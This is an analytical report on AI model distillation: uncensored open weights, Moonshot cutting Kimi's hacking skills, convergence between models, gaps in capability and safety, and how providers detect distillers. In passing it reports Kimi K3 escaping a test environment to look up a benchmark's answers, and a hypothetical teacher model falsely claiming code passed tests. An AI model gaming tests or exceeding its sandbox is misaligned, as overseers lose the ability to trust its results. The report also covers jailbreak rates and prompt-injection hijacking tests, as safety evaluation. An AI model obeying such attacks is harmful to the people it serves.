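Some users want models that never refuse, and open weights let other people remove the refusals. Hobbyists publish "uncensored" versions of popular open-weight models. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. Later that year, the American start-up Nous Research launched its Hermes 4 models with a test that gives models higher scores for answering requests that others usually refuse. Novelists and security professionals may have good reasons to want such a model, but someone planning an attack can download it too.

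These derivatives also affect the original developer's incentives. Users who dislike the original model's refusals can switch to a derivative instead of a competitor's model, so the developer loses less by keeping the refusals, but the refusals protect fewer people. A restriction is more likely to survive retraining by others if the developer leaves the dangerous ability out of the model than if it teaches the model to refuse.

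### Moonshot restricts its own model

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in.

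In the test, the model receives a known flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint, and must write a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's figures for four models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
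| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of the new hacking ability presumably came with better general coding, which Moonshot wanted to keep and which a filter for security material doesn't remove.

Outsiders have not checked these figures, and Moonshot's test may be easier than it sounds. It requires full control of the target, which K3 achieved on a third of the tasks. In July, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, and it never gained full control. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals were doing little to prevent attacks before the change.

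Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). By Maier's account, Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This relative standard permits more hacking ability every time a competitor releases a stronger model. It also doesn't account for a closed model's provider being able to monitor users and cut them off. Moonshot gave up that control when it released the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Other people can now train the model on the missing material.

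Moonshot had good reasons to make the removal and gave up little by doing so, since the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, again by Moonshot's figures. The company was under pressure from Washington, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. That probably wasn't the original reason for the removal, because Moonshot would have needed more than a week to change two stages of training, but the company may have expected the proposal.

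Moonshot couldn't have copied this restriction by distillation, because a teacher's answers don't show what its developer left out of the training data. But it could have read about the idea, since OpenAI had disclosed in 2025 that it filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models.

The same announcement reports that K3.1 Pro makes fewer false claims, an improvement that customers do pay for. On Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro, a much larger relative change than the cut in hacking ability.

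### How alike are models from different developers?

Competing models still differ a great deal in how they refuse, which suggests that safety behaviours don't spread easily. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a test in which researchers pushed six models to compromise on a value. Claude Opus refused and offered an acceptable alternative on 91% of the items, followed by GPT-5 at 89%, Qwen at 61%, DeepSeek at 41%, Gemini at 23% and Llama at 12%. The two most similar models, Claude Opus and GPT-5, come from competitors and have no known teacher model in common. The wording of refusals has also differed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each had a different stock sentence for refusing without explanation. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons.

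*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether models give in to an insistent user by sending 60 models from 13 developers the same conversations, in which a user repeats a demand over four turns. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and in another, the user wants a doctor's note for a day when they weren't ill. Newer and more capable models gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.64 between giving in and a public index of capability. The same trend appeared within most developers' series of models, so resistance to pressure has been rising at several companies at once.

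How a model resists still depends on who made it. Anthropic's models tend to name the user's feeling, give a warning, and suggest an alternative, while OpenAI's do less of all three. On six further conversations, the rate of giving in ranged from 7% for Anthropic's models to 58% for Meta's. That range exaggerates the usual difference between developers, because Parikh chose conversations on which models disagreed, and a single turn in one conversation accounts for most of the gap. He also used his own judgment to decide which position a model should keep.

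Models are much more alike when a question has many good answers. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh asked 105 models to name things such as a tree or a tool. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, whereas 31% of people in an older survey named it first. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar convergence in longer answers, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) attributes much of it to the measure used, which rates any two answers to the same prompt as similar. Exact matching of single words avoids this problem.

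Models from different developers also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and still reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

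### Shared teachers, shared data or shared methods?

Shared web data is the best explanation for the one-word answers. Parikh compared the probabilities four base models gave to the most popular answers in each category. They already ranked the most popular answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by training Llama's 8-billion-weight base model to write metaphors. Their examples didn't mention time, yet the trained model often compared time to a river. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model ignored it.

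Distillation from a shared teacher could still introduce new habits, despite Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning only reveals and amplifies habits from pretraining. The model in their study learned an implausible comparison after five to seven copies of the same example, and a large distillation set could repeat a teacher's habits thousands of times. Recent web data also contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and other models, so a base model can pick up a closed model's habits during pretraining, before any deliberate distillation.

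Shared methods also have a clear effect. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of answers matching the most common one from 23% to 54%, and later training hardly changed it. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions. Fine-tuning can also make models diverge. Two DeepSeek models descend from the same base, but one was among the more conventional models in Parikh's census and the other was among the most unusual.

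But supervised fine-tuning is also when a model trains on a teacher's text, so the effect of fine-tuning is hard to separate from the teacher's. Asked to pick any word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. OLMo's base model never chose it in 199 tries, while the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time. In the fine-tuning data, an artificial random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation, but it is what one would expect if models had passed the word on through synthetic data.

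The best evidence that a model learned from a particular teacher comes from shared arbitrary habits that neither the task nor text on the web seems to explain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks in *When Agents Look the Same*. They excluded the software tools that every successful model used and focused on optional choices, such as whether to check a booking again before cancelling it. They combined how often models agreed on optional tools with how similarly they ordered actions and reused results, and had another model score the wording from 1 to 5.

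| Model | Similarity in tool use | Similarity in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6% | 3.05 |
| Kimi-K2 | 77.9% | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 75.9% | 2.40 |

With reasoning on, Kimi-K2 was about as close to Claude Sonnet as another Claude model was. The small gaps in tool use mean little, since DeepSeek R1's score rose from 78.6% to 81.1% on a different sample of the tasks. Agreement on optional choices is more informative. On tasks that both models completed, Kimi and Claude agreed on 66% of these choices, compared with 20% for GPT-5 and Claude.

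Yang and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 records of Claude at work. Its similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Shared methods would be unlikely to move a model towards one competitor and away from another. This makes distillation a plausible explanation for Kimi's habits, though Moonshot might also have trained Kimi in software designed around Claude, which could encourage the same choices.

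No single explanation covers all the similarities. Pretraining seems to account for most of the agreement on ordinary answers, and learning from a teacher model for some of the specific habits of agents. Refusals still vary widely between developers, probably mostly because of each company's own choices. The cause of shared errors is largely unresolved. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), known features of the models explain 34–62% of the variation in how often two models agree when both are wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although there is no publicly stated relationship between them.

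### One fault in many models

A common teacher matters most when people use one model to check another. Suppose two models each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 1% of requests. If half of each model's misses come from a blind spot that both learned from the same teacher, both miss the same 5.3% or so. A third student of that teacher would also miss the 5% that comes from the shared blind spot.

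Faults that appear often in a teacher's ordinary work are the most likely to spread through distillation, since hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different base models. If a teacher regularly claimed that its code had passed tests it never ran, thousands of distilled transcripts would teach students the same habit, and a checking model trained on the same teacher might accept the false claim. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that different models often give very similar answers, so training on several teachers would help less than it might seem.

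Correcting a model doesn't correct the models distilled from it. A provider that finds a fault in its model can retrain the model and tell its customers, but it can't warn a developer that distilled the model without its knowledge. That developer's model keeps any fault it inherited until someone finds the fault there and trains it out.

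## What does distillation do to the gaps between developers in capability and safety?

The best Chinese models are now a few months behind the best American ones. Distillation has probably helped narrow this capability gap, although nobody has measured by how much. Tests of released models also show a safety gap, meaning a difference in safety behaviour and safeguards between models of comparable capability, but much of it has a simpler explanation than distillation.

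### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. SCSP used Epoch's chart to estimate the gap between the leading American and Chinese models, which was about 26 points in September 2023. The gap was down to about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and was back up to about 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

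American scores have risen since then. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported 166 for both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The November issue gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is 16 points above Kimi K3, but Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, so the current gap is probably smaller. The gap on any one day depends heavily on who released a model last. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model five points behind on 1 September and described the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

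Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag in days, using a different index. He counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with a given score to the date an open-weight model with the same score had its weights released. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had beaten it. R1's lag was longer than K3's, even though the gap in Epoch's points was at its smallest when R1 came out. The two indexes differ,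 but closed models also gain points faster than they did before 2025, so the same lag now means a larger gap in points.

The measured gap also depends on the test. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its win over Fable 5 on a front-end coding test. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another general index. Government testers have found larger gaps. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Zhipu's open-weight model about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

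Two of CAISI's software tests show why such judgements differ. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private test, in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test may be harder, but a developer can also train towards a public one, with or without a teacher model. Old tests can hide a gap altogether, as on CAISI's school mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 and its American rivals all scored 95% or more. For a related reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models from different years.

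### How many tokens did the campaigns supply?

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert made the best-known estimate of how much text Chinese developers took from Claude. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February would amount to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens.

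The fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1 is a useful comparison. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates it at 6.4 billion tokens, based on about 800,000 examples at an assumed 8,000 tokens each. Epoch has elsewhere used 5,000 tokens per example, which gives 4 billion. The table applies Lambert's assumption to each developer in the February count and compares the result with the 6.4 billion estimate.

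| Developer | Tokens from Claude | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |

An equal split of the extracted text among the three companies would give each about 8 to 21 times R1's set. CNAS therefore overstates the difference when it writes that the text would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude" even if the companies divided it. By Anthropic's count, the split was far from equal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than the set it had used a year earlier.

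Lambert concluded in February that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic's September report weakens that conclusion, since it attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Assuming the same number of tokens per exchange as before, these would contain 120 to 300 billion tokens.

All these totals probably overstate the amount of new text. A coding agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so a long session can contain the same words dozens of times. Developers also discard weak answers. But even a tenth of Moonshot's or MiniMax's February total would add substantially to a fine-tuning set. Lambert's team at the Allen Institute for AI used 20 billion tokens for its Olmo 3 model, and he considers ten times as many reasonable.

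### What does a developer gain from the text?

Chinese developers have much less computing power than the leading American companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. It tentatively concludes that distillation could make up for a severalfold difference in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one.

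Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model into smaller Qwen models. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
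| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Epoch estimates that on GPQA these students matched models with several times as much pretraining, and that on MATH they matched models with hundreds of times as much or more. Distillation can therefore save a developer much more pretraining for one narrow skill than for a generally capable model. Epoch's comparisons for broad ability are rougher. Olmo 3 beat similar open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats that reduction as an upper limit on what distillation saved.

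Lambert is more sceptical. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after Kimi K3's release, argues that distillation mainly gives a model a start in a new field, such as research-level physics, and that long rounds of filtering and reinforcement learning have to follow. Reinforcement learning now accounts for a large share of a frontier model's ability, and most of the cost of this training comes from having the model write its own answers, which a teacher cannot do for it. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that researchers have repeatedly made students worse by training them on a better model's answers.

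The White House claims that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to build K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on K3. Older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot used heavily, may still have had an effect.

Moonshot AI attributes the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning on the same base model. The company has an obvious reason to say this, and it doesn't disclose where its fine-tuning data came from. But the explanation is plausible, since we would expect large gains from reinforcement learning if Lambert's description is right.

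### The main reason or one of several?

A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people close to Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of them gave public figures to support their claims. Both sides have an interest in their answers, since Washington is trying to restrict distillation and Chinese developers want credit for their engineering.

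A rough calculation shows why Epoch's estimate can't settle the dispute. Suppose that effective computing power at the frontier, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. A developer with a tenth of that power and no other help would be 12 months behind. If distillation doubled what it could do with its computing power, it would be about eight months behind. A threefold gain would cut the lag to about six months and a fivefold gain to under four. The actual lag of the best open-weight models has averaged four months this year, which leaves eight months of catching up to explain. Depending on what "several times" means, distillation could explain anywhere from less than half of those months to all of them. The tenfold growth rate is an assumption, and slower growth would make each gain worth more months.

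CNAS says that isolating the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the training data, and the distilled text is scattered across several American providers. Each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, the result might not apply to later models, because using a teacher model to grade answers can have a different effect from copying its reasoning.

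Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation has narrowed the gap in capability. CNAS points out that Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. This pattern could appear if their developers had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, or if they had put limited resources into the skills that customers pay for. SCSP likewise cautions that the narrowing of the gap doesn't show what caused it.

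CNAS nevertheless considers the indirect evidence strong enough to act on. It argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't run such elaborate campaigns without some benefit, and it cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". China's industry for producing expert training data is also smaller than America's, so Chinese developers have more need of a substitute. These are good reasons to believe that distillation helps, but they are little guide to how much, because a company short of chips would pay for some API accounts even for a modest gain.

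A change in the gap over the next year may not clarify distillation's effect. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If both measures take effect together, a wider gap won't show which of them caused it.

Distillation can also narrow the gaps among developers that trail the leaders. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled a skill from a closed American model and published its own model's weights, other developers can freely distil the skill from that open model.

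### How safe are the released models?

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested six models on 50 harmful prompts, using an automated jailbreak that rewords requests to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreak succeeded on every prompt against DeepSeek-R1, 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview.

CAISI published its own tests of three DeepSeek models that September. With a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely on average as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their working material. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says the evaluation responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also requires CAISI to look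 for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. This political mandate is a reason to read CAISI's choice of tests critically, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 was more mixed.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 requests for help with openly malicious hacking | Refused most, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
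| 10 tasks in which an agent writes a working attack | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but far more than American ones |
| Hijacking with 31 published attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored by an automated search | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but less long than American closed ones |

Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so some of the jailbroken answers were probably of little use to an attacker. The hacking tests are more worrying because the model recognised a request that stated a criminal purpose but helped when the same kind of work looked like an ordinary programming job.

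Kimi K3 behaved similarly when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the test doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

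The evidence on whether Qwen models are safer than Llama models is mixed. Before any further training, a Qwen model was safer than Llama in the multilingual test by Zhang and colleagues, but an older, smaller Qwen model was less safe than Llama in the template experiments by Budathoki and colleagues. These are small models, and neither study was designed to rank developers.

American models have also differed greatly from one another. In the Cisco test, the jailbreak's success rates against two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were 60 percentage points apart, while its success rates against GPT-4o and Meta's Llama were only 10 points apart. A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to how well the model resists jailbreaks.

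### Do distilled models lack safeguards because of distillation?

Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lose their teacher's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says only that safety measures don't necessarily transfer, but CNAS summarises the Forum's position without that qualification, as if the loss were part of the definition of distillation. The tests above show weak safeguards in models whose developers have been accused of distilling Claude, but they don't show that distillation was the cause, because they don't rule out the other explanations.

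The simplest alternative explanation is that GLM-5.2 was tested without external filters. For the safeguards tests, CAISI used American models as the public gets them, including any filters that block questions about hacking or biology, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights. The tests reflect the options available to someone choosing which model to misuse, but they compare models with filters to a model without them. A student model could not have inherited those filters from any training data, because they are separate from the model itself.

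CAISI's capability tests suggest that filters account for much of the difference in hacking. CAISI switched off the filters around Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but left their trained safety behaviour in place. The two models then earned 38% and 41% of the points for turning flaws in Chrome into attacks, compared with 21% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Claude and GPT-5.5 may have refused some steps, but their training didn't stop them from doing this work. If GLM-5.2 had learned all of Claude's trained caution, it might still have written the exploits.

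Biology is harder to judge, because CAISI doesn't report how the American models responded to biology questions without filters. Less safety training could explain any remaining difference. Zhipu published no results for safeguards or resistance to hijacking, which suggests that neither was a selling point, though it may have tested them privately. Llama's result in the Cisco test shows that a model can be poor at resisting jailbreaks even if nobody has accused its developer of covertly copying a closed rival.

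Open weights are a separate problem from distillation. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals by training it further or editing its weights, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Open-weight models have this weakness whether or not they were distilled from a closed model, and a distilled model with private weights wouldn't have it.

Distillation could still weaken trained refusals somewhat. In the controlled experiments, fine-tuning on harmless answers weakened them, and the campaigns against Claude collected mostly coding and reasoning answers. GLM-5.2's behaviour is consistent with this, since it refuses harmful requests in conversation but complies with them when working as a coding agent. But a developer that wrote its own safety examples mainly as short conversations would get the same result without distillation.

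A developer accused of distilling a closed model can still release one with working refusals, which counts against the view that distillation strips safeguards away. DeepSeek's model from May 2025 complied with nearly every jailbroken request in CAISI's test. GLM-5.2, released a year later by another company that Anthropic accuses of distillation, refused most of the jailbroken requests it was given. The requests and jailbreaks weren't identical, and the models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't measure improvement over time.

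### Has capability spread faster than safety?

Safety has lagged behind capability in some areas. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models in CAISI's safeguards tests, which included Opus 4.6. The gap is therefore not only the result of comparing an older generation with a newer one. GLM-5.2 did well enough on openly malicious requests and published hijacking attacks that there is little sign of a lag in those areas.

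Followers are also further behind in hacking than in most other areas, which limits the harm for now. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with the average of four months in general ability. But followers' models are already good at hacking. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhipu's newer GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users and worked out how to exploit the flaws. It compromised six recent versions of the browser without human help, for about $1,000 each, but failed to do the same with Chrome.

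Distillation contributes to the safety gap most clearly by making models more capable. If training on Claude's answers brought an open-weight model to a given level of hacking skill several months sooner, it also let anyone use that skill without filters or account checks that much sooner. This would be true even if the model had inherited all of Claude's refusals, because its users could train them away.

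## How do providers detect and obstruct distillation while it is happening?

A provider can look for customers who are distilling its models, and it can limit how much useful training text the models return. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they had made their models' hidden reasoning much harder to extract. Ordinary answers are harder to protect because every paying customer has to receive them, and distillers can train on them too.

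### Signals in the traffic

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds. Prompt signals come from what a customer asks for and what the model returns. Identity signals include the account's age, email address and payment method. Network signals show where a request comes from and whether that matches the account details. Behavioural signals appear over time, for example when many accounts use the same template or switch to a new model as soon as it comes out.

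Providers can rarely identify distillation from a single prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any consultancy might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods.

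Innocent customers can look like distillers. A company that uses a model to sort a million invoices sends repetitive requests in bulk, and so does a researcher running a benchmark. Providers therefore have to combine several signals, which is hard when different companies hold them.

| Company handling the request | What it can see | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, through its own API | All four kinds of signal | May see little or nothing of requests sent through cloud platforms |
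| Cloud platform | All four kinds, for the models it hosts | Has promised its customers privacy |
| Routing service | Its own customers' accounts and network addresses | Earns money from each request and has no duty to share what it knows |
| Unauthorised reseller | Varies, but some can read the prompts | Makes its living by hiding its customers |

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to AWS, not Anthropic, and AWS promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want that promise, but a distillation campaign spread across OpenAI's own API, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's may look like three unrelated customers. Cloud platforms also have less reason than developers to look for distillers, since they sell access to many developers' models, including those of the Chinese companies that Anthropic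 accuses of distillation.

A routing service such as OpenRouter passes each request to whichever provider offers the best price or performance. If it uses its own credentials, the provider doesn't learn who the customer is. Some developers run routing software themselves, so no third party has a record that links their requests.

Resellers can disguise identity, location and much of a customer's behaviour, but the prompt still has to reach the model. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes of prompts, which are short codes computed from the text, and look for similar or matching ones. Companies could then find out whether they had received the same prompts without sharing what their customers wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI already share some indicators with other companies, though legal uncertainty slows this down.

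### Classifiers and false alarms

Both companies screen individual requests with classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. OpenAI described its defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, one classifier checks each request for an attempt to extract reasoning, and another checks the model's output, including the text it passes to outside tools. OpenAI also trains the model on attacks that once succeeded, so that it refuses them but still answers ordinary requests for an explanation.

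Anthropic reports that its two-stage classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Even at a rate that low, wrongly flagged requests could outnumber the distillation requests caught, because distillers probably send only a small share of all requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 10 million requests, 0.1% of them from distillers. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9,000 requests from distillers and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

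| Sender | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Other customers | 9,990,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 18,990 |

Only 47% of the flagged requests come from distillers. If the defences reduced distillers' share of all requests to 0.01%, only about 8% of the requests flagged by the same classifier would come from distillers. If a provider drives distillers away, its alarms will therefore become less reliable unless it also lowers its false-alarm rate.

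Looking at whole accounts helps a lot. In the same example, suppose the provider investigates any account with at least three flags in 100 requests. If false alarms were independent, it would investigate fewer than one in 6,000 ordinary accounts and nearly every account used only for distillation. But they aren't independent, because a customer whose legitimate work resembles distillation will trigger the classifier repeatedly. Accounts that carry many people's requests are also hard to judge this way, so investigators still need payment details, timing and the other signals.

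### Linking accounts and checking identities

OpenAI looks for connections between suspicious accounts and then acts against the whole group at once. It reports acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began, according to 许's story *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

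Fast detection matters because a ban stops only future requests, and the distiller keeps any responses it has already saved. Resellers can also budget for bans, and CNAS found one that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

Identity checks are meant to make replacement accounts harder to get. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's new usage policies, in force since 20 November, require companies to pass a review before they resell direct access to its models. Companies that only build a model into a feature of their own app don't need approval.

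### Hiding reasoning and tying it to one conversation

OpenAI calls a model's reasoning trace "protected reasoning", and both OpenAI and Anthropic normally show customers only a summary of it. A model in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning, so Anthropic's API also returns a copy of the trace, encrypted with a key that Anthropic holds. The customer's software sends this copy back with the next request.

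With newer models, the API restricts where that copy can be used. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* describes two checks. The API first checks whether the current model may read the reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, can't read reasoning from the stronger Claude Fable 5.1. The API then checks whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed, including the standing instructions and the list of available tools.

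Suppose a customer asks Claude to plan a database migration, then asks a follow-up question. If the software adds the question to the end of the conversation, Claude can use its earlier reasoning. But if the software has also shortened the first message to save space, that reasoning is no longer valid, and the API either rejects the request or drops that reasoning and any that followed. OpenAI introduced a similar restriction with GPT-6.2.

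### How much do exact traces teach?

These measures are worthwhile only if a student learns more from the exact trace than from the summary, which the customer receives anyway. To test this, OpenAI had one of its Astra-class models do programming and defensive security work. It trained copies of a single student model on either the summaries or the exact traces of that work. After a light round of reinforcement learning, OpenAI ran both versions on two security tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The reasoning budget in the table is the amount of text the student could write while working.

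| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

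At the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens, the student with exact traces did better on both tests. It did worse on ExploitBench when the budget was small, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. The teacher had done only permitted, defensive work, yet the student got better at attacking software. OpenAI concludes that a large supply of exact traces can give a student skills beyond the tasks it was trained on.

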